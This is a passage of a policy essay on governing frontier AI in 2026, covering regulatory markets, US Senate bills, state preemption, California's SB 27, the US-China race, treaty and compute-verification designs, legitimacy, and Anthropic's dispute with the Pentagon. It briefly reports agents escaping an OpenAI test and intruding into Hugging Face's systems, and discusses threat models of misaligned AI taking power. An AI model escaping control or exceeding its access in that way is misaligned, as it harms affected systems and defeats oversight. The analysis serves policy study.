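Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different way to supply the expertise that governments lack. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which develops an idea they first published in 2019, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must hire one of them and follow its rules. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks their results and can withdraw a licence.

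Private regulators are appealing because they can pay salaries closer to the industry's and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. Amodei's June proposal also allows for licensed private testers, but they would test models to common standards, while Hadfield and Clark's regulators would also design the rules.

The weak point of Hadfield and Clark's proposal is that developers choose who regulates them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their mortgage investments and could take their business to a rival agency. The agencies gave top grades to many investments that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lax regulators by looking at outcomes, which works for frequent accidents. But with a catastrophe that might happen once in twenty years, a careless regulator would have the same perfect record as a careful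 one for most of that time. Having the government assign testers to developers would remove much of the problem, but it would also reduce competition.

### One objection in the Senate

On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would require safety testing before developers release new models (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). He used unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and fails if any senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, and Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Company leaders signed the voluntary White House accord the same day.

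Cruz was open to an AI law and, as chair of the Commerce Committee, was negotiating a bipartisan safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published that morning, quotes him saying he was frustrated that they had no agreement. The two senators confirmed that the committee would not act before the November election.

A Republican's bill also met an objection. Earlier in the month, John Kennedy had tried the same procedure for his AI Emergency Button Act, an AI "kill switch" bill, as reported in The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026) defended Paul, arguing that senators needed to understand the subject better first.

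One senator is enough to stop a bill this way, so these failures are weak evidence of how many senators want regulation. They do show that regulation could not pass Congress quickly, even in the month when four leading developers publicly backed a slower pace. From January, the new majority can give such bills committee hearings and ordinary votes. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever passed, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, since Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that even Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

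### Can Congress override the states?

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, without replacing them with federal safety rules, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress had not passed an override by early December 2026, so the state laws stood.

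Since then, supporters of preemption have begun to offer concessions in exchange. The Senate negotiators' September draft would have overridden state AI laws but given the federal government the power to block models. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues for a single national law in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. He says differing state rules are costly and confusing, and thinks earlier digital technologies have shown this.

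Opponents want federal law to set a minimum. Amodei says states should be free to go further in most areas. A 16 September letter to the Senate's leaders agrees, and warns Congress not to eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026), and signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute.

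The more state laws differ, the harder it is for developers to comply with all of them. New York and Illinois largely followed California, so a developer that complies with one state's law already meets most of the others' requirements. Compliance would get harder if California capped research and other states didn't. But a strict state law would also protect people most while Congress was deadlocked. A reasonable compromise would be for Congress to override state rules only on subjects where federal law already imposes a comparable duty. Mowshowitz would allow something like this, within very narrow limits.

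### Would the companies write the rules?

Sacks accused OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through rules that would keep out smaller rivals. Large developers can also capture regulation by getting rules so weak that the developers hardly have to change.

So far there is more evidence of weak rules. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators also weakened the bill's pared-down successor, SB 53, trading away provisions on safety and liability after the technology industry lobbied them. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), reports that late amendments narrowed the bill's protection for whistleblowers. New York's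 legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned unreasonably dangerous releases and set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. Negotiations with the governor cut the fines to a tenth of those amounts and removed the ban.

There is much less evidence of rules designed to keep out newcomers. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from most of SB 53. California's proposed SB 27 would apply only to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Compulsory tests for every model would be a bigger burden on small companies, so Sacks's worry is more relevant to Amodei's plan. But Parekh notes that the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier.

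Companies also influence policy by hiring the people who understand it. Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves. They don't show that anyone slanted a conclusion, and a state with few experts can hardly refuse to consult those who might later work for a developer, but it could make them wait a year or two before taking such a job.

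To prevent capture, the coalition behind the ARI letter would have the government set binding standards and require independent audits, so that companies control neither. Companies could still lobby legislators and agencies, but they would have to persuade people outside the company, often in public, which an unregulated developer doesn't have to do. One test of a rule proposed by a company is whether it would burden that company. Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would be at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself.

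### Slow governments and fast models

Legislators can write durable rules only if they let someone else update the details. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, shows how the state gave up some of that flexibility. Earlier drafts of the bill let the attorney general update the law's definitions. In the final version, the Department of Technology recommends changes, which the legislature must then pass, so a threshold like 10²⁶ operations could stay in force long after it became outdated. SB 27, by contrast, would let the state change its limits over time.

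Delegating to the industry is even faster, but riskier. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that the regulator had not fully understood the flight-control system responsible. An agency that relies on industry experts needs enough expertise of its own to notice their mistakes.

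How much harm a slow regulator does depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the government must show that a model is dangerous before blocking it, the developer can carry on during any delay. If the developer must show that the model is safe, delay holds up the launch, which gives the company a reason to supply good evidence quickly. Aircraft certification puts the burden on the manufacturer. Amodei's June proposal is ambiguous about who bears it. He writes that models should be blocked if they don't meet high standards, but the power he describes applies once someone has determined that the risk is unacceptable. A waiting period avoids the problem more neatly because it runs whether or not officials have understood the model.

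### Reaching inside the company

Rules on release don't cover a model that a developer uses only to build the next one. Existing law regulates this internal use only lightly. Under California's SB 53, large developers must send state officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Signatories to the Act's code of practice agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, but it is debatable how far the European Commission could act against a developer over a model it never releases.

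The ARI letter asked for examinations before internal as well as external deployment. SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December, would go much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe two of its limits in *Analyzing SB 27*, both of which would begin on 1 April 2027. A developer could use only a set percentage of its computing power for frontier research, which includes training and experiments. And for a set period after the last change to a model's weights, the developer could train, test and sell the model or use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, so their enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat. Still, the bill is the clearest attempt so far to turn the designs for slowing down into law.

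Mowshowitz also endorses SB 27. He says he would not have backed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks the urgency justifies that risk. Someone who expects AI to improve more slowly could accept all his other premises and still prefer to wait for Congress.

Enforcing such a rule would be harder than enforcing a rule on release, because only people inside a company can see which model its research agents run on. The state would need audited records of computing power, evaluators on the premises or employees willing to report violations. SB 53 protects only some of those employees. A developer might also move the restricted work to data centres or subsidiaries outside California and argue that the state has no authority there. A federal law would stop developers from avoiding the rule by moving the work to another state,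 but not by moving it abroad.

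## Can coordination work between rival states?

American laws, and pacts between American developers, leave Chinese developers free to carry on. Amodei accepts this as a limit on his own plan, and he argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party pulled ahead, he warns in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), they would take the risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and even if nothing went wrong they could "militarily dominate democracies," for example with AI-driven drones.

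### Spending a lead

Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese developers, each new generation of models takes everyone four months to build, and a US rule adds two months to each American generation. The lead shrinks by two months per generation. After four generations it is down to one month, and Chinese developers catch up halfway through the fifth, 27 months after the rule began. By then the Americans are nine months behind where they would have been without the rule. A stricter rule would end the lead sooner, but the total delay by that point would still be nine months.

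This assumes that Chinese developers' pace doesn't depend on what American developers do. It may, because some Chinese progress seems to come from American models. Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic complained in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The AI Futures Project argues that a US slowdown would therefore slow China too, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for stronger models to distil.

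If half of every American delay passed on to China, the lead in the example would shrink by one month per generation, and American developers could fall 18 months behind their old schedule before losing the lead. In general, a lead of L months allows a delay of L/(1 − f) months, where f is the share of the delay that passes on to China.

Nobody has measured f. *America First*, a Substack essay that describes itself as speculation, makes a similar argument and suggests tracking how much each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. It also describes a scenario in which American companies delay releases while their internal progress continues. Delaying releases would protect the lead but do little about the danger from models that developers use only internally.

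Estimates of L vary almost as much. In late 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues thought that if the US alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). In April 2026 the writer Sebastian Mallaby called the race a dead heat after a reporting trip to four Chinese cities. Chinese firms had got around American chip controls by renting data centres abroad, according to *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026), a summary of his article. If he is right, and an American delay would do little to slow China, Amodei's limit allows hardly any slowdown.

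People also use different measures of which country is ahead. Bauschard points out that the US could have the best model at mathematics while China has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A general ranking doesn't show whether either country can do something to the other that it couldn't do before. Most comparisons also rely on released models, and American developers have stronger ones they haven't released.

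Anthropic wants to widen the lead over China. Tarun Chhabra, who testified to the Senate for the company in December 2025, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also argues that democracies can stay ahead because they lead in computing power.

Lifland doubts that any realistic lead is long enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which requires a deal with China. He would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as the US could without losing. But a failed negotiation would use up part of the lead, and with a six-month lead, the US could not wait long for an answer.

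### The case for racing, premise by premise

Some people think the US should not slow down at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct this view before attacking it. They define AGI more strictly than most, as AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The case for racing to build it has four premises:

1. Developers could build AGI soon.
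2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors don't gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all the others.
3. Every country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is racing to AGI, or probably will.

Supporters add that AGI would bring cures and economic growth, so people should want it early. They also argue that a slowdown wouldn't help alignment research much, because researchers need advanced models both to study and to use as assistants. And if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a decisive one.

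On this view, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main reply accepts all four premises for the sake of argument. Even then, they say, racing increases several dangers to the country that wins:

- misaligned AGI takes power from people
- whoever controls an obedient AGI uses it to dominate everyone else
- a country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI
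- rapid changes disrupt one part of society after another until the whole breaks down
- people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer control their own institutions

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If each had a 5% chance, independent of the others, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23%. If the added danger makes racing alone worse than joint restraint, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

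They then question premise 2, that the winner could dominate everyone completely. Bauschard argues that a country needs minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers to turn a better model into a fleet of drones. This argument is persuasive for a lead of a few months, but less so if AI can soon design and run the factories itself.

On premise 4, they grant that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But they find that certainty implausible, and add that a country can influence its opponent's behavior through deterrence and offers of cooperation. This is a good argument against speeding up, but a weaker one for slowing down alone, because Chinese companies could overtake an American industry that had stopped just by continuing at their present speed.

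Some people in those companies already feel they are racing. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own specialist skill within a year. He writes that if he held up his company's work, other companies would destroy his career anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. One researcher's post is weak evidence of Chinese government policy, but it went viral, and his reasoning is much like that of American developers who say they can't stop alone.

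The argument from alignment research has aged badly if, as Amodei thinks, researchers already have plenty to learn from current models.

### Being overtaken, going to war or losing control

In October 2026, two of the same philosophers and the political theorist Matthew Rendall published *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which groups the dangers of a race between the US and China into three kinds. A country that starts a race may lose it, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI, in which case neither country wins.

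Their account of how a race could lead to war adds the most. Governments can count each other's missiles, but they have only imprecise tests of AI capability, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. One might also fear that its rival would soon be able to find its nuclear submarines or shoot down all its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, even by a superintelligence. But a government that wrongly fears a first strike may still be quick to shoot in a crisis, and automated weapons would leave it less time to think.

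In Amodei's strategy, a longer lead gives American companies more room to slow down, but Bauschard warns that an overwhelming lead might make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. So export controls could reduce the risk that China overtakes the US while increasing the risk of war. How much they increase it depends on whether China believes the US would use its advantage, and the US would find it hard to make a credible promise not to.

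Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. They want the US to improve safety, both alone and with others, without provoking a race. But a government's intentions can change before outsiders learn of it, so an American president would want more than this judgement before agreeing to stop.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The US once tried to avoid an arms race through negotiation, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. In March 1946 a group of advisers led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, proposed putting the dangerous parts of atomic energy under international ownership. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, contributed many of the ideas.

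The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself, leaving countries only the safer work. It rejected a system in which countries ran their own plants under inspection, because the same uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb and inspectors would have had to guess at each country's intentions. Under the proposal, any uranium plant outside the authority would be a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with it. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that a country that seized the ones on its own soil would gain no great advantage.

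Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman chose as negotiator, presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. He added swift punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The US would give up its bombs in stages, after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first, and insisted on keeping its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

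The veto was the most public disagreement over the Baruch Plan, but the order of concessions was a deeper one. The plan asked the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the US still had bombs, and the Americans would know how to build more even after giving those up. Both governments also made agreement harder. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and might well have refused any terms, and the US tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks.

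A treaty on AI would raise the same problem, because a freeze would leave China in second place. But the gap is narrower than it was in 1946, when the Soviet Union was three years from having the bomb. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones. Another difference is that nobody in 1946 thought the bomb might act on its own. If both governments come to believe that superintelligence could escape its owner's control, each will have a reason to stop developing it even if it doesn't trust the other.

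### Three designs for a deal on AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) comes closest to the Acheson–Lilienthal idea, proposing that only one international laboratory be allowed to develop advanced AI. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would instead have the US and China lead a coalition that stops everyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, suggested in 2026 that governments agree in advance on a sign of very rapid AI progress. When it appeared, the US would pause briefly, for example for a month, and call an international convention to write the treaties the situation required.

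| Design | Who builds advanced AI | Who inspects | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multinational developer | Only the shared laboratory | Member states check each other, and cloud companies watch for large training runs | Members, through their own laws and limits on chip exports to outsiders |
| A halt | Nobody | Coalition inspectors, plus American and Chinese intelligence agencies | The coalition, with sanctions if necessary |
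| A triggered convention | Existing developers until the trigger, then whoever the treaties allow | An expert panel decides whether the trigger has occurred | The US during the pause, then whoever the treaties name |

As the only developer, MAGIC would have no one to race. It would begin with models no stronger than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and expand their abilities only if that worked. Members would share the benefits, which gives countries with no hope of winning a race a reason to join. But the proposal doesn't address whether governments would agree to it. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that one secretive laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many competing ones, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. MAGIC would also concentrate a great deal of power, and countries would fight hard over who ran it.

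The halt avoids that fight because nobody gets the technology. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. The upper limit is below what DeepSeek used for its main model in 2024, so it would rule out nearly everything the leading developers now train. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the US would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and everyone would forgo useful AI. They accept these drawbacks because they think a superintelligence built with current methods could well cause human extinction, but a reader who puts that risk at one in a thousand would probably not accept them.

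They also calculate that if only the US and China reached an agreement, another country's developers would catch up in a couple of years. Their coalition would therefore have to recruit nearly every country, by offering security and access to computing power for permitted uses and by threatening sanctions.

Forethought's convention is the easiest to accept because it requires the least from governments today. But it depends on the panel recognising the trigger in time. METR's attempt to measure the acceleration at Anthropic took eleven weeks, even with the company's help, and still produced an estimate with a wide range. The short pause is another weakness. The United Nations argued over the Baruch Plan for six months without reaching agreement, and a convention on AI would have to settle more questions in less time, unless diplomats had drafted most of the answers beforehand.

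### What one country can check inside another

All three designs rely on limiting computing power, because chips are physical objects and so easier to track than ideas. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so new chips are fairly easy to track from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find, and for these Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, spying, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

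Large data centres are hard to hide, since they use as much electricity as a town and satellites can photograph them. Small ones are easier to conceal, so the draft treaty forbids anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden group of 16 would take about five years to reach the treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, but only about 18 days to pass the lower limit of 10²². The rule on chips therefore helps enforce the ban above the upper limit much better than the duty to seek approval above the lower one. A government could also link a hundred hidden groups, which in theory would reach the upper limit in 18 days, though slow connections between them would slow them down.

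Once inspectors have found the chips, the draft treaty would first have them determine whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Initially, this would require continuing physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might reduce the number of visits needed, but engineers have not yet developed them to the standard a treaty would need. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

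Research into better algorithms is the hardest thing to verify. A researcher or an AI system can use just a few chips to discover how to train the same model with fewer operations. If such discoveries made training three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit on training operations over time to compensate. Scher and colleagues would also outlaw the research, but a cheating government could hide a small team far more easily than a data centre. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that further advances could weaken it. AI systems have since taken over much more of the research.

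A limit on the pace of AI development is harder to verify in a rival country than a halt. To check that a Chinese company was waiting 60 days before using a new model in its research, an American inspector would need to see which model was doing which job, and probably some of the code. Neither government would readily show a rival that much. Inspectors would need less access to verify a ban on large training runs, though such a ban demands more of each country.

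### Where diplomacy stands

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September 2026 with two small agreements on AI. The two governments set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits, and promised to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China's State Council called it an "AI" one (statements quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), note that the leaders finished their talks without a formal agreement on AI.

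An incident channel could matter a great deal if one state might mistake an AI accident for an attack. If the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July had broken into Alibaba's systems instead of Hugging Face's, Chinese officials might have taken it for an attack by the US government. US officials could have called quickly to explain that it was an accident, but only if they knew. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. During those days, US officials would have had no explanation to give. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* that before the summit, officials had also discussed sharing early warnings of threats. Those warnings also depend on companies noticing what their models do.

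US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the United States and China had launched the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what anyone may build.

The two leaders also seem to differ about how dangerous AI is. In Washington Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, as ChinaTechNews's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports. These statements suggest that the United States may need as much persuading as China to accept a deal, though American advocates of one often assume that China would be the reluctant party.

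Even so, China reacted with hostility to Amodei's September essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry took it as more proof that the US wanted "technological hegemony in AI." Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admits China's cooperation is needed while asking for restrictions on chips and models to hold China back. Amodei repeated both requests in November and praised the incident channel.

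The two requests are compatible in principle, since the US negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union while restricting technology exports. But Amodei offers China little in return for slowing down. Scher and colleagues suggest giving members access to computing power for permitted uses. The US could similarly offer to sell China chips, monitored by inspectors, in return for slowing down. Anthropic would have to give up its position on export controls to support this trade, and the US would have to trust the monitoring.

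Two events in November suggest that Chinese officials take the risks seriously. On November 3, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Later that month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

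Unlike a lone academic's warning, an essay in *Qiushi* shows what the Party is willing to have its officials read, but it does not commit the government to anything. The planned legislation will be a better guide. If it limits how Chinese companies train models or use them internally, it will burden those companies, and American negotiators will have a reason to believe that China would accept similar limits in a treaty.

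## Who has the right to decide?

A treaty between the United States and China might make AI safer for everyone, but nearly four fifths of the world's people live in neither country and would have no part in making it. A rule can work well even if its makers had no right to impose it. Authority is legitimate when people have good reason to accept its decisions, including those they disagree with. People who voted for the losing candidate in an election usually still obey the winner's laws because they accept how the winner was chosen.

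### Four grounds for authority

People who claim authority over AI appeal to four main grounds, each of which favours different candidates.

| Ground | Whom it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Developers' researchers and outside evaluators | Knowing the size of a risk doesn't settle who should bear it |
| Ownership | Developers' managers and shareholders | Property rights don't include a right to endanger others |
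| Consent of the governed | Elected governments | Foreigners never consented |
| Being affected by the outcome | Everyone, through international bodies or direct participation | No institution can collect everyone's views and act on them |

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know better should therefore be in charge. An evaluator might find that a model has a 1% chance of helping someone cause an epidemic, but testing can't establish whether the medicines it might help discover are worth that risk. Expertise gives people a strong claim to be heard on how large the risk is, but hardly any special claim on whether it is worth taking.

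Ownership supports a developer's right to refuse better than its right to proceed. Someone who owns dynamite may decline to sell it but may not set it off beside a neighbour's house. Similarly, a developer can claim the right not to build a model, or not to sell it for some purpose, without claiming the right to release a dangerous one.

Elected governments have the advantage that voters can remove them. *We need to democratize AI*, an IAI News article by the philosophers Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas, argues that legitimacy depends mainly on accountability, and that the OpenAI board that fired Altman in 2023 lacked it. But American voters can hold only American officials to account, and China's leaders don't face competitive elections.

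Political philosophers call the last ground the all-affected principle. Its main difficulty is that nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made. Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that, taken seriously, the principle would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. That seems much less absurd for a technology whose developers say it could endanger humanity than for a town's parking rules.

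### The industry, its critics and the Pope

OpenAI has endorsed government authority in principle. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June, argues that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules, and that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI. Two weeks later Altman told G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026).

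The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* contrasted OpenAI's statement with Anthropic's proposal, made the same week, that the leading companies work out how they could pause together. The two positions are compatible, since companies can design a way to pause and let governments decide when to use it. But whoever drafts the options has considerable influence over the decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, notes that a developer offered a full framework just as Washington was searching for one.

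The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects to giving the industry that influence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower race. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

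Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside a company could stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay, he argues, will eventually apply for one. If the industry's funders match the salary, the evaluator depends on them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

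Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block releases. Karpf's objection about pay is stronger, but bank regulation offers an answer. American national banks pay compulsory fees that fund one of their federal regulators, so no bank can withhold money from an examiner it dislikes. AI developers could fund evaluators in the same way.

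Defenders of company discretion argue that a business may choose what it sells and on what terms. That is narrower than claiming a right to govern AI on everyone's behalf, which hardly anyone does for companies. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, defends that discretion in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that a ruling against Anthropic "undermines commercial contracting autonomy."

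In August 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a meeting of Catholic legislators that AI oversight can operate at local, national and international levels (Holy See Press Office, 2026). On 30 October, he told AI scientists that many ethical principles for AI are already known and that the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice, Catholic World News reported. International oversight fits the all-affected principle better than any national law does. But international bodies mostly answer to governments, including unelected ones, so an international decision isn't automatically more legitimate than a national one.

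### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The simplest answer to who should decide, "the government," leaves a lot open. One example is the dispute that began in late 2025 between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense).

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing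 law didn't address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not directly see how the department used the model. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep sabotaged or compromised products out of government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

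The department issued formal designations under two laws, which send challenges to different courts. The table compares the rulings.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement statute, known as section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
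| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly every claim | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She noted that it had kept pursuing a contract with the company right after labelling it a danger, which is inconsistent with treating it as a suspected saboteur. FIRE, EFF and other free-speech groups had supported Anthropic in the case with their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

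Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court majority's view that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic cannot turn Claude off remotely, but it shapes each new version through training, and the department will need new versions. The majority reasoned that a supplier that limits what its product can do may be "manipulating" it under the law, even with good intentions.

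The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the two courts disagree about the government's motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the appeals court found a contract dispute. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

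### What each side would win

If Anthropic wins, a company can refuse to sell a model for a particular use without losing its unrelated business. Lin wrote that the department is still free to choose another supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that plenty of others had never raised its concerns. But there are only three leading developers. If all three refused the same use, the military would have to give up that use or rely on a weaker model, and unelected executives would have set a limit on national defence.

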